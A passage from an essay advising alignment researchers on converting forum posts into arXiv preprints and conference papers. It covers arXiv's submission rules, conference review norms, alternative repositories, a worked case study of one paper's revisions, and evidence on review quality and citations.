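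Acceptance at a workshop isn't enough to get a position paper onto arXiv. *Attention Authors* refers to review at "a journal or a conference". A commenter in a Hacker News discussion started by dw64 (2025) quoted another sentence from arXiv, which describes workshop review as generally less rigorous and "not enough" for these papers. The commenter disagreed, arguing that specialist workshops often have better reviewers than large conferences, which may well be true of a workshop on alignment.

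The rule is ambiguous for conceptual research. A paper that proves a theorem or proposes a new classification makes an original contribution, so its author can reasonably call it a research article. Rice and Manheim's paper set out people's reasons for working on one approach to AI safety. A moderator today might well call that a survey or position paper and ask for proof of peer review.

According to Jones (2026), arXiv also changed its endorsement rules on 21 January 2026. First-time authors now need an endorser even if they have an email address from a reputable university or research institute. People who have already posted in the same section are still exempt.

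*Math Endorsement* says that authors in mathematics may still qualify automatically if they have an institutional email address and claim a paper that a co-author submitted. The same combination might work in computer science, so a fellow with an institutional address should claim any joint paper on arXiv as soon as it appears.

Everyone else has to ask for an endorsement from someone who has written several papers in the area, and arXiv counts only papers submitted between three months and five years ago. Each abstract page has a link that shows which of the paper's authors can endorse. The endorser should know the applicant or look at the paper, but only needs to check that the paper suits the subject area and that its author knows the basic facts of the field. arXiv asks applicants not to email large numbers of potential endorsers at once.

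An endorsement is a small favour to ask of a mentor but an awkward one to ask of a stranger. *Open Letter* (2026), which an independent researcher published on the repository Zenodo, describes a dispute about the endorsement requirement. The researcher had argued that the requirement disadvantages some groups, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and was told that arXiv could not make exceptions. The letter gives only one side of a single case, but it suggests that an author without contacts should look for an endorser early and not count on arXiv's support staff for an exception.

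### Penalties for unchecked AI output

In May 2026 Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. 404 Media quoted his examples, which included invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes or a note that the numbers in a table are illustrative. He wrote that after the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them.

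Sigurðsson later described the second part of the penalty more mildly. He told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement and that arXiv imposes the peer-review condition in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension. It typically lifts the condition after three papers that meet it. Maruccia (2026) reported that moderators must verify the evidence first and that authors can appeal before a ban becomes final.

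arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, so one fellow's careless use of a chatbot could cost a mentor a year of preprints. This gives mentors a strong reason to check the references themselves. It also makes it risky to give a freelancer or a language model the last look at a paper.

arXiv may struggle to enforce the policy. It runs a detection program and takes complaints from readers, but the research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) warned that the policy might be impossible to police at scale. Zhao and colleagues also found that arXiv's moderators catch only a minority of invented references. But the papers stay public, so readers can still report them long after moderators let them through.

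### The monthly limit

arXiv's latest change, which took effect on 1 October 2026, limits each person to two new papers per calendar month, in any category. A limit of three papers under consideration at once has also applied since 2024. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the new policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers.

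Submissions to the Artificial Intelligence category, where many alignment papers go, grew more than sixfold in two years, while those to other categories roughly doubled, according to The Insider (2026). Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in the limit's first month. Most authors never write three papers in a month, so the limit may be restraining the few who do without changing the total much.

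An author with one forum post to convert could still reach the monthly limit of two submissions if the paper is rejected twice. The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the limit, whereas papers the author deletes before publication don't. Uploading a printed web page to see whether it is accepted can therefore use up one of the month's submissions. If Nanda made his two attempts in the same month today, he would have to wait until the next month for a third.

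The limit also weakens a suggestion from one of Brauner's readers, that someone other than the authors could find good posts, convert them and submit them. Another commenter had already doubted that arXiv would welcome an account that posted papers by many different people. The limit applies to whoever submits a paper and not to all its authors, as telescoper (2026) pointed out in a blog post, so one person could upload at most 24 papers a year. Even that would need special permission, since *Submission Guidelines* expects authors to submit their own work and allows third-party submissions only under limited conditions. Someone else can still typeset the paper, but the author should upload it.

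### Two papers under the present rules

Suppose a fellow and an experienced mentor have tested a way of detecting deception in language models. Their paper reports new experiments, so the position-paper rule doesn't apply. If the mentor uploads it, they won't need a new endorsement, and the moderators will probably recognise the mentor's name. If the paper also uses a conference template and has correct references, it could be public within a day or two.

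The main difficulty is that the mentor may have other fellows. If five teams finish papers in October, the mentor can upload only two that month, and someone else has to submit the other three. A team whose fellow already has an endorsement can submit without the mentor, so programmes could reduce the problem by getting fellows endorsed before the papers are due.

Suppose someone with no university or employer affiliation has written a popular forum essay arguing that companies should not train models to hide their reasoning, and has never used arXiv. To post it there, the author would need to rewrite it as a paper and find an endorser. Because it argues for a policy, it would also need to pass peer review at a journal or conference first. A workshop might accept it within weeks, but arXiv won't count that as peer review.

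The best route is probably a conference that reviews position papers separately. ICML has had a track for them since 2024, and NeurIPS added one in 2025. On ICML's 2026 timetable, the author would have waited about three months for a decision, compared with a day or two for the experiment. If the paper was accepted, the author could have submitted it to arXiv with proof of acceptance and an endorsement, though arXiv reserves the right to refuse work that a journal or conference has accepted.

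The mentor's paper would find readers without arXiv, through the mentor's name and the conference. An unknown essayist has more need of the search listings and the respectable citation that Brauner described, but the rules require the essay to pass peer review first.

### Other repositories

An author whom arXiv turns away can still get a stable, citable copy of a paper elsewhere, as Byrnes did on OSF. A commenter who found arXiv's moderators hostile to independent researchers recommended PhilPapers, a philosophy site with a milder policy. Zenodo takes research material from almost any field, and universities often run their own repositories. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to arXiv's position-paper rule by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to deposit such papers there, where each immediately gets a DOI, a permanent identifier.

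Some other repositories also moderate submissions. Under SocArXiv's *Moderation Policy*, a moderator reviews each paper before it appears, and each new version as well. SocArXiv serves the social sciences, so it suits an essay on AI governance better than one on neural networks.

Sites such as OSF and Zenodo make a paper citable more reliably than they attract readers. Few machine-learning researchers browse them for new work, and arXiv's daily mailings don't cover them. Before choosing a site, an author should search Google Scholar for a few papers already posted there. If they don't show up, the new copy will do little for readers like the research consultant, who never looked beyond indexed publications.

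### Forum posts and anonymous review

Conferences are more relaxed than arXiv about work that began as a post. The main machine-learning conferences use double-blind review but allow a signed post on LessWrong, even though a reviewer could find it by searching for the title. In its 2025 call for papers, NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper because a version with the authors' names was on arXiv, a personal website or social media. It told reviewers not to search for such versions, but a reviewer who found one by accident could still review the paper. ICML and ICLR also accept papers that are already on arXiv.

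The submitted file has to be anonymous. Authors must remove their names, acknowledgments, and any links to code under their own accounts. ICML's 2025 rules also barred the submission from referring to the non-anonymous version. This is awkward when the paper builds on an earlier forum post that others have already cited. Authors usually cite that post as if someone else had written it and avoid phrases such as "in our previous post". Changing the submission's title also makes reviewers less likely to accidentally discover who wrote it.

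Anonymity is weaker in practice for alignment papers than for most others. Few people work on some topics, so a reviewer who knows the subject well may have read the forum post months earlier, or commented on it. The rules don't require authors to prevent this. An author who wants a fully anonymous review would have to keep the work off the forum until the decision, and would lose the early comments that make posting first worthwhile.

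### What counts as prior publication

These conferences don't count a forum post or a preprint as prior publication, because neither has gone through peer review for a proceedings or a journal. Their dual-submission rules do bar papers that another archival venue has already published, so an author can't submit a lightly edited ICLR paper to NeurIPS.

Conferences differ on whether a workshop paper counts as a prior publication. NeurIPS allows papers from earlier workshops if they didn't appear in published proceedings. ICML's 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop, for example, was non-archival and had two formats, with limits of four and eight pages. But NeurIPS warns workshop organisers that some computer vision conferences count a peer-reviewed workshop paper of more than four pages as a prior publication. A team that may later submit to one of those conferences should choose the four-page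 format.

In *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, Jagielski tells researchers to check each venue's rules, particularly on simultaneous submissions. When a paper exists in several versions, he considers the conference version the least controversial one to cite, but he almost always prefers to read the arXiv copy because authors usually keep it up to date. An author who also has a forum post can add a link at the top of the post to the version that readers should cite.

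### Talking about a paper during review

Authors can discuss their work in public while a conference is reviewing it, but they shouldn't say which conference. In 2025, NeurIPS asked authors not to put labels such as "under review at NeurIPS" on public versions. ICML had a similar rule and strongly discouraged authors from advertising preprints on social media during review.

A LessWrong linkpost could count as the kind of publicity ICML discouraged, since its purpose is to bring readers to the paper. ICML didn't ban such publicity, so a plain linkpost that doesn't mention the conference is unlikely to get a paper rejected. A cautious author can publish the linkpost before the submission deadline. "Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" appeared on the forum while NeurIPS was reviewing it, which NeurIPS's rules allowed.

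ICLR makes more of the process public than the other two. It posts submissions on the website OpenReview without the authors' names, along with the reviews and the authors' replies. If it rejects a paper, the reviews stay online and the authors' names appear. A forum author used to public criticism may not mind, but a fellow applying for jobs might not want employers to find a harsh review alongside the preprint.

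### Reviewing other people's papers

Submitting to a conference can also oblige authors to review other papers. ICML and ICLR have required each team to provide a reviewer from among its authors, unless nobody on the team has published enough to qualify. NeurIPS warned in 2025 that it could reject papers by authors who were grossly negligent as reviewers.

The reviewing duty may not apply to a first-time author working alone. On a fellowship team, it usually falls to the mentor. If the mentor reviews four papers and spends four hours on each, the submission takes another 16 hours. An author comparing a conference paper with a preprint should count these hours along with the time spent on the rebuttal. The reviewing also has some public value. Seb Farquhar complained that few conference reviewers know alignment well, and this can only improve if more alignment researchers review.

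### Journals and conferences for alignment

Alignment researchers have recently founded venues that could help authors whose work doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. The Alignment Journal is the closest fit. It allows preprints, so an author can publish a forum post and put an experimental paper on arXiv before submitting it. A conceptual paper would have to go to the journal first, because arXiv asks for such papers to be peer reviewed. Acceptance by the journal should satisfy that request, but the journal is too new for anyone to have tested this with arXiv's moderators.

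The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its scope includes ethics and policy as well as alignment, so it is a plausible place for an essay about how companies should behave. Before choosing any new venue, a forum author should check whether full peer review comes before acceptance, since that determines whether arXiv is likely to take a position paper afterwards. The author should also check whether acceptance counts as final publication, since that determines whether they can still submit the work elsewhere.

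### An order of steps

An author who hopes to turn a forum post into a conference paper can satisfy these rules by taking the following steps in order.

1. Decide whether the work reports new results or mainly argues for a view. If it argues for a view, choose a journal or a position-paper track now, and leave arXiv until after acceptance.
2. Publish the forum post, without mentioning any conference, and collect comments.
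3. Ask for an arXiv endorsement while the comments are coming in. A mentor or co-author is the best person to ask, and a stranger will want to see a draft.
4. Rewrite the post as a paper in the template of the intended conference. Every author should read the final version, and one of them should open every reference.
5. If the paper reports new results, upload it to arXiv at least a week before anyone needs the link, because a moderator may put it on hold. An author who notices a serious mistake should delete the submission before arXiv announces it, so that it doesn't count towards the monthly limit.
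6. Submit a short version to a non-archival workshop if the team wants early criticism or a chance to meet people, after checking that the intended conference allows this.
7. Submit an anonymous copy to one conference or journal, citing the original post in the third person. Find out beforehand which author will have to review.
8. After acceptance, put the final version on arXiv and link to it from the forum post. arXiv limits authors to one replacement a week after the fifth version, so it is better to collect small corrections and make them together.

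## Whether formal submission improves the work

Rewriting a forum post as a paper can expose gaps in the argument. Submitting the paper to a conference can improve it further, because reviewers can point out problems the author missed and a deadline or a rejection can push the author to run more experiments. A preprint has no deadline and nobody has to review it, so an author who stops there gets only the benefit of the rewriting. Byrnes and Manheim both accept that a preprint is often worthwhile, so they disagree mainly about how much the work improves after that.

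### Writing to a paper's standard

Manheim gave the most specific account of which parts of the writing help. Looking back on the paper he converted with Rice, he counted the extra text, figures and citations as "substantive valuable additions". He didn't think anything of substance came from switching to a scholarly style or from struggling with LaTeX's margins and TikZ, a package for drawing diagrams in code. He didn't say how many hours each part took.

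It makes sense that these tasks differ in value. An author who extends an argument has to supply steps that forum readers would have filled in, and may find that one of them doesn't hold. Looking for citations can show that someone has already done the work, which Manheim thinks a referee would otherwise point out. Changing only the style can leave both problems undiscovered.

Still, Manheim was judging his own paper, and nobody else compared the two versions. He also says that reviewed work forces him to think more clearly, but part of that benefit may come from knowing that a referee will look for mistakes and can turn the paper down. arXiv's moderators don't check arguments, so someone writing only for arXiv feels less of that pressure.

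In the discussion under *Review AI alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, Seb Farquhar put sharper thinking and writing first among the advantages of peer review. He thought it also made research easier for other groups to use, caught some errors and helped readers find the most important results, though imperfectly in every case. He warned that learning to write for machine-learning conferences takes up much of the first year or two of a PhD, but he thought a lot of that practice was useful in itself.

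An author can apply most of these standards to a forum post. Writing a paper mainly helps by prompting the author to do so, since a forum post has no set related-work section and no reader insists on one.

### One result in three versions

Three public versions of a project on how language models keep track of uncertainty show when the improvements happen. Adam Shai (2024) published the first, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, on the Alignment Forum on 16 April 2024. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) put a paper with the same title on arXiv on 24 May and presented the final version as a poster at NeurIPS on 11 December.

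The team wanted to know what a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, learns internally when its only training task is to predict the next symbol. They generated training data from simple processes with hidden states. In one of their illustrations, the process repeats a cycle of 0, 1, then a random bit. An observer who knows the pattern but starts watching partway through has to work out where in the cycle the process is. The probabilities the observer assigns to the possible positions are called a belief state.

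Suppose the observer considers all three positions equally likely and then sees a 1. The fixed 1 always produces that symbol and the random bit produces it half the time, so the two explanations have weights of 1/3 × 1 and 1/3 × 1/2. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 for the fixed 1 and 1/3 for the random bit.

Different belief states can lead to the same forecast for the next symbol. An observer who sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. An observer who sees 1 and then 0 also gives them equal odds, but because the 0 could have been either the random bit or the start of a new cycle. The two observers have different forecasts for the symbols after that. Shai predicted that a transformer would distinguish such belief states, even though its training rewards it only for predicting the next symbol.

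The theory gives the exact position of each belief state when plotted as a point. The team could therefore use ordinary linear regression to look for the same arrangement in the network's activations. In the forum post, Shai did this for a process called Mess3, whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. He found a close match to the fractal in the network's last layer.

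That correct prediction was impressive, but it was weak evidence that the network represents information about symbols after the next one. In Mess3, belief states that are far apart also tend to give different forecasts for the next symbol, so a network that represented only those forecasts might have produced a similar picture.

The first arXiv version closed this gap with a second process, RRXOR, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-symbol forecast. Shai and colleagues found the predicted arrangement in the combined activations from all the layers, but not in any single layer. Differences between next-symbol forecasts explained only 31% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations. In the NeurIPS version, Shai, Marzen and colleagues added the missing comparison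 with differences between the true belief states, which explained 95%.

| | Forum post | First arXiv version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes tested in the text | Mess3 | Mess3 and RRXOR | Mess3 and RRXOR |
| Layers examined | Last | Each layer, and all of them combined | The same, plus the last layer after a normalisation step |
| Checks | Snapshots during training, and shuffled labels in a footnote | Also a test on held-out data, with measured errors | Also whether better predictors match the theory more closely |
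| Rule for updating beliefs | Left as an exercise, with a link to the answer | Equation | Equation |
| References | Links | 16 | 33 |

The biggest improvement therefore came before the NeurIPS reviewers could have influenced it. The conference deadline was 22 May, two days before the paper appeared on arXiv, and one of the paper's references lists that day as its access date. The deadline probably determined when the team finished, but it didn't give them the idea for the second experiment. Shai had already mentioned in the post that the pattern was spread over earlier layers in some unpublished experiments. When a commenter asked to see this and suggested combining the layers, Shai replied that he had already run some of that analysis on RRXOR and would soon have more thorough results.

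Writing the paper gave the team a reason to finish and show the experiment, but they could have included it in the post. Shai came to the same view in a review of his own post about 600 days later, where he said the most concrete thing he would change was the missing RRXOR experiments. He had spent a long time on the presentation while people around him told him to just publish.

Writing up the methods also forced the team to be precise. The arXiv version describes a network with one attention head (a component that draws on earlier symbols) per layer, while the post describes one with four. Either the team used a different network for the paper or one description is wrong, and a reader trying to reproduce the result would need to know which.

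The changes between May and December were smaller. Shai and colleagues measured the activations after the network's final normalisation step and got an average error of 0.0003, compared with 0.0004 when measured before that step, so where they measured hardly mattered. They discussed related work at more length and explained that the belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than the network has, so it could store them only in compressed form. They also corrected the description of their test processes from 3 hidden states to between 3 and 5.

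Some claims also became more modest. In May the team said they had explained how transformers "encode and utilize" information beyond the next symbol. By December they claimed only to explain how transformers encode it, and said they hadn't directly tested whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. This is an improvement, because the experiments showed only that the network encodes the information.

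Reviewers often ask for changes like these, but comparing the versions doesn't show who asked for them. Two of the most interesting additions drew on other people's work at a hackathon, a short event for working on research problems. Shai had announced it in his post, and it took place in June, after the conference deadline. One participant, Rick Goldstein, set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted RRXOR perfectly without the linear arrangement the team had found. Another, Keenan Pepper, found the belief states in recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time.

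Goldstein's result changed how the team could interpret their own. If a network can predict perfectly without the linear arrangement, then the theory alone doesn't imply that trained networks will have it, so finding it in them is a discovery about training. The team learned this because they had made the work public and invited people to try it.

Scrutiny also continued after the paper was accepted. Shai and his co-author Paul Riechers founded a research organisation, Simplex, which describes the NeurIPS paper as an expansion of the original work (Simplex, 2025). In his later review of the post, Shai said that Simplex had a team looking for faults in the theory. One of its tasks was to test more precisely whether networks represent the distant future or only the next symbol, the question the RRXOR experiment was meant to answer.

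### Preprints and published papers in other fields

Biomedical researchers have compared larger numbers of preprints with the versions that journals later published. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature* (Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues, 2020) used a checklist of details that a paper ought to report. The published versions of 56 preprints reported 4.7 percentage points more of the items than the preprints did, or about one more item on a checklist of 20. A separate comparison of 76 preprints with 76 unrelated journal articles found a similar gap of 5 points. The differences were larger in the raters' judgments of how clearly the title and abstract presented the main findings.

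Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared preprints from the first months of Covid-19 with their journal versions. The number of figure panels and tables hardly changed. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of the papers about Covid-19 and 7.2% of the others, but most of those changes didn't alter the overall conclusion.

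Between May and December, the belief-state paper kept the same seven main figures and the same central finding, but its explanation became clearer and its claims more careful. Review probably produces this kind of improvement more often than a new conclusion.

These studies are only indirect evidence about alignment research, and their designs could understate or overstate how much review improves a paper. The comparisons between preprints and their published versions included only papers that a journal eventually published, so they missed any that authors abandoned after a referee found a fatal flaw. But authors also revise on their own initiative or because a colleague noticed something, so reviewers didn't cause every change. Journals give authors months to revise, while a machine-learning conference often gives them about a week to reply.

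Rejection might improve papers too, since the authors have time to do more work before they submit again. Calcagno, Demoinet and colleagues (2012), in *Flows of research manuscripts among scientific journals reveal hidden submission patterns*, surveyed 923 journals in the biological sciences. Papers that had first gone to another journal received more citations than papers published by the first journal their authors tried. Revision may explain the difference, but people are also more likely to give up on weak papers after a rejection, so the ones they resubmit would be better than average even without revision.

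Nanda's grokking work has the same ambiguity. The paper that followed arXiv's two refusals was much stronger than the post, but the moderators can't have suggested its new measurements, because they offered no criticism of the research. At most, the refusals gave Nanda another reason to turn the post into a proper paper.

### Inconsistent decisions and useful comments

People who think conference review is worthless often point to two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers, in which the committees disagreed about 23%. In both years, a second committee would have replaced roughly half of the accepted papers.

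If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them. The real committees disagreed less often than that, so their decisions depended partly on the papers themselves, but the outcome for a borderline paper still depended heavily on luck.

Both experiments measured agreement about a yes-or-no decision. Two reviewers can notice the same missing comparison and disagree about whether it is serious enough to reject the paper. They can also notice different but real problems. Suppose a paper has eight genuine flaws and each of two committees has an independent 50% chance of noticing each one. Each committee will find four on average, but they will have only about two in common. They may well reach opposite decisions, but either committee will give the author about four valid criticisms.

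The same disagreement could arise if most of the comments were wrong, so the experiments don't show that reviews are useful either. The experiments are good evidence about how much an author can learn from an acceptance or a rejection. To find out whether the comments helped, someone would have to check them against the papers, or compare the papers before and after the authors responded.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 experiment they had run and estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted, they found no correlation between scores and later citations. An author who submits mainly for criticism can ignore the score and still use the comments, unless they also need the acceptance for a job application.

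The founders of *An Alignment Journal* plan to publish a reviewer's guide with each paper because they think an accept-or-reject decision leaves out most of what the reviewers learned. The guide will help readers more than authors, who see their reviews anyway.

### The quality of current reviews

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a system of language models to give reviewers private feedback on their drafts, and tested it in a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The system pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. It sent feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, and reviewers could ignore it.

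Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, lengthening them by an average of 80 words. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The reviewers chosen to receive feedback also had longer discussions with the authors afterwards. This suggests that authors often get vaguer criticism than their reviewers could give if someone pointed out the unclear comments.

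Most reviewers changed nothing, however, and the trial didn't measure whether the papers got better. Longer reviews can also look better than they are. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with uninformative text. The ICLR researchers asked their raters specifically about the revised content, so padding probably doesn't explain the whole result. But an author would rather know how many of the new comments led to a correction.

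The Alignment Journal's founders list private feedback of this kind among the longer-term developments they are watching. Their task would be easier than ICLR's, because a small journal that pays its reviewers can also return a vague report and ask for a better one.

Some reviewers now have a language model write the whole review. In *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), *Nature* reported an analysis of about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 by Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews were written entirely by AI and that more than half showed signs of AI use. The company has an interest in finding such text, and detectors make mistakes, but even half that share would affect many authors. If each of a paper's four reviews independently had a 21% chance of being fully AI-written, the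 chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.79⁴, or about 61%.

An AI-written review can contain good criticism, but an author can get one by giving the draft to a language model, without submitting to a conference or waiting three months. The author can also ask follow-up questions and try several models. Formal submission therefore adds less as reviewers rely more on the same tools, unless a reviewer has checked the output and knows which objections matter.

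It makes sense for an author to ask an AI model for objections first, fix the real problems it finds, and then show the draft to people. Otherwise a reviewer may devote most of a short report to problems the author could have found in an afternoon.

### Criticism without submission

Authors can get comments on a forum post without any extra work, but some posts get none. When Adam Shimi asked in February 2021 which Alignment Forum posts he and his colleagues should review, one author suggested a post that had never received any feedback. Another wanted comments on a post he had co-written about quantum computing and alignment, a subject few forum readers could have discussed in detail.

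Shimi and colleagues published their reviews. One reader asked whether they got the authors' permission, because some people would find a public review so uncomfortable that they might stop writing. One of the organisers replied that peer review shouldn't be private and that anyone posting on an open research forum should value a thoughtful review, but he agreed that telling authors beforehand was probably a good idea. Someone who submits to a conference has already agreed to be reviewed, and at NeurIPS a rejected paper's reviews normally stay private.

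LessWrong later tried a larger version. Its users review and vote on older posts each year, and they had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. In *Review AI alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, a member of the site's team asked people who wanted more peer review in alignment to take part. He hoped this would serve as a test for a better process, and said that reviewing one set of posts had helped him find new directions for his own work.

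The timing limits how much such a review can help the author. One participant in the discussion thought detailed criticism was more useful soon after publication, and that a review two years later was better for judging whether the work had mattered. When Shai reviewed his own post, for example, he could see which experiment he should have included in it, but he had published that experiment in the paper long before.

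Forum and conference reviewers also tend to look at different things. One commenter thought LessWrong discussions said a lot about whether research is worth doing but not much about whether its details are right. Rohin Shah agreed that academic reviewers mostly concentrate on details. They usually need only a brief assurance that the paper addresses a recognised problem and adds something new.

Shah had argued that reviewers could fix the problems he saw in alignment posts only if they reasoned better than the authors. Another commenter replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah accepted the point, but still didn't expect forum reviewers to catch much. The commenter's argument is stronger for conference reviewers, who are more likely to recognize a wrong statistical test or a missing standard comparison. The author's friends may have missed these problems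 for the same reason the author did.

Forum reviews can be very thorough. One reviewer on the Alignment Forum spent about eight hours on a post and its accompanying paper, half of that on rereading the paper and refreshing their memory of earlier work. A conference reviewer with four papers to review is unlikely to spend that long on each. But the forum reviewer warned that the topic was outside their area of expertise, and no editor was responsible for finding someone better qualified.

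The Unjournal comes closer to journal review. It pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, then publishes their reports and ratings with any response from the authors. It doesn't accept or reject papers, so authors can keep revising their work and still submit it elsewhere. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended it to people who want expert feedback and a public rating without the tedious parts of journal submission. Researchers would put their work online, get a permanent identifier from a repository such as Zenodo, and ask for an evaluation.

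The Unjournal focuses on economics and other quantitative social science, so it suits a paper about how AI will affect wages better than one about what happens inside a transformer. The Alignment Journal is a better fit for technical alignment work, but authors have to submit to it in the usual way.

A good mentor has one advantage over all of these: a mentor can tell a team it is asking the wrong question before the experiments are finished, while a reviewer can only do so afterwards. But mentors often help choose the question and become co-authors, so they share the team's blind spots and some of its interest in a favourable answer. Farquhar worried about groups of alignment researchers who all feel good about their own work and don't engage with other people's concerns. Submitting a paper gets it read by people outside such a group, at least if the reviewers don't belong to it.

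Formal submission also obliges authors to respond to criticism. A forum author can ignore an awkward comment and the post stays up, but a conference author who ignores a reviewer's request for a comparison may have the paper rejected, so authors usually do the comparison. Reviewers can misuse this power. A commenter on Krueger's post who generally wanted more formal publication complained that reviewers make authors cite the reviewers' own unrelated papers and remove statements the reviewers dislike. Authors can undo some of that damage in the arXiv version, as Nanda advises, and keep the comparison.

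## What credit and readers a formal version brings

A formal version may bring an author more readers, citations from other researchers, and a better reputation with employers or funders. The last two are forms of credit, and they can come separately from readers. A government analyst who finds a preprint through a search may use it without citing it, and a job applicant can benefit from a conference paper that none of the interviewers has read.

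### Who finds the paper

Forum posts don't reach some readers, and the clearest example is still the research consultant whose evidence summaries left out nearly everything that neither Google Scholar nor the publication databases indexed. A preprint doesn't need peer review to get past this filter.

A preprint can also appear in databases its authors never sent it to. Manheim and Garrabrant listed their 2018 preprint, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, under finance and statistics as well as artificial intelligence. IDEAS, a database of economics research, now has a page for it with a suggested citation and a list of works that cite it, including a 2019 paper by Oliver Braganza about how researchers choose their sample sizes. Braganza may have come across the idea some other way, but Garrabrant's forum post had no comparable route into an economics database.

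Submitting a paper to a conference doesn't by itself get it into academic search engines. In August 2026, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) looked up 232 ICLR 2025 submissions in one such search engine, Semantic Scholar, and found records for only 163 (70%). Most of the missing papers had been neither posted as preprints nor accepted by the conference. Anyone could read them on ICLR's review site, but a person relying on Semantic Scholar would not have found them.

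Estimates of how many rejected papers remain visible outside the review site vary widely. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that 28.8% of 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 did. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, found a later record for 70.2% of those from 2019 to 2025. The periods mostly overlap, so the teams probably searched in different ways. Even by the higher estimate, about 30% of rejected papers had no such record. An author who wants readers should therefore post a preprint whatever the conference decides.

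An indexed paper may still go unread. *Position* (2024), a paper about AI influencers, examined social-media accounts with large audiences that regularly share other people's new arXiv preprints. The papers they shared received more citations than papers they didn't share, and a causal analysis suggested that the sharing was partly responsible. Because these accounts pick from arXiv, a preprint there makes an author eligible for this publicity but doesn't guarantee it.

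### How many citations a conversion brings

Manheim's record is the only one in the LessWrong discussion with numbers. Other researchers cited the Goodhart's law paper 7 times in its first year and 50 more times by the time he wrote about it. The conversion took about 100 hours, or less than two hours per citation. About a year after he posted his other two conversions, the MTAIR report and the paper with Rice, Google hadn't indexed any citations to either.

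Some of that difference may come from slow indexing. The researchers who looked up the ICLR papers found that their earlier citation counts for recent work had been too low because the index was incomplete. Manheim didn't mind that the paper with Rice got less attention, because it had taken less work than more technical papers and gave people a more authoritative reference for the arguments. Still, his three papers had 57, 0 and 0 citations, so an author thinking of converting a post shouldn't expect 57.

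Nobody knows how many citations Garrabrant's post would have received without the paper. Researchers do cite posts directly. MATS records 18 citations for "SolidGoldMagikarp", for example. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) reports that journal articles also increasingly cite preprints that no journal has published. An author who mainly wants citations may therefore get many without submitting to a conference.

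Well-known authors are likely to gain most. In *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, Miura and Sakata (2025) measured how unevenly citations are spread among preprints. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper has them all. They compared each category of preprints with ten journals of similar subject, age and average citation count. In every category, citations were spread more unevenly among the preprints than in the journals, and the coefficient for preprints overall was 0.88.

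Brauner had argued that early citations lead to later ones. Miura and Sakata found that this effect was no stronger among preprints than among journal articles, so it can't explain the extra inequality. The authors' reputations seemed to matter more. Researchers with highly cited journal articles had an even bigger citation lead over their colleagues in preprints than in journals. Miura and Sakata suggest that people are more cautious about citing a preprint by someone they haven't heard of.

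If they are right, peer review should help unknown authors by giving readers another reason to trust them. But the inequality was much the same whether or not the preprints later appeared in a journal, which counts against that idea. The study also left out conferences, where most machine-learning researchers publish, so it provides little evidence of how much acceptance at NeurIPS would help a fellow.

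### Why papers with preprints get more citations

*An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024) examined about 122,000 journal articles, mostly biomedical, a fifth of which had appeared first as preprints. The articles with preprints had 20.2% more citations than the others, after adjustment for field, date, number of authors and the authors' earlier record. The average article had 5.1 citations in the study's database, so the advantage is about one extra citation. The study didn't count citations to the preprints themselves, which would have made the advantage larger.

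The study compared journal articles that had preprints with journal articles that didn't. Testing Brauner's argument would require comparing forum posts that became preprints with posts that didn't, and nobody seems to have done that. The result would also be hard to interpret, because authors convert their better posts.

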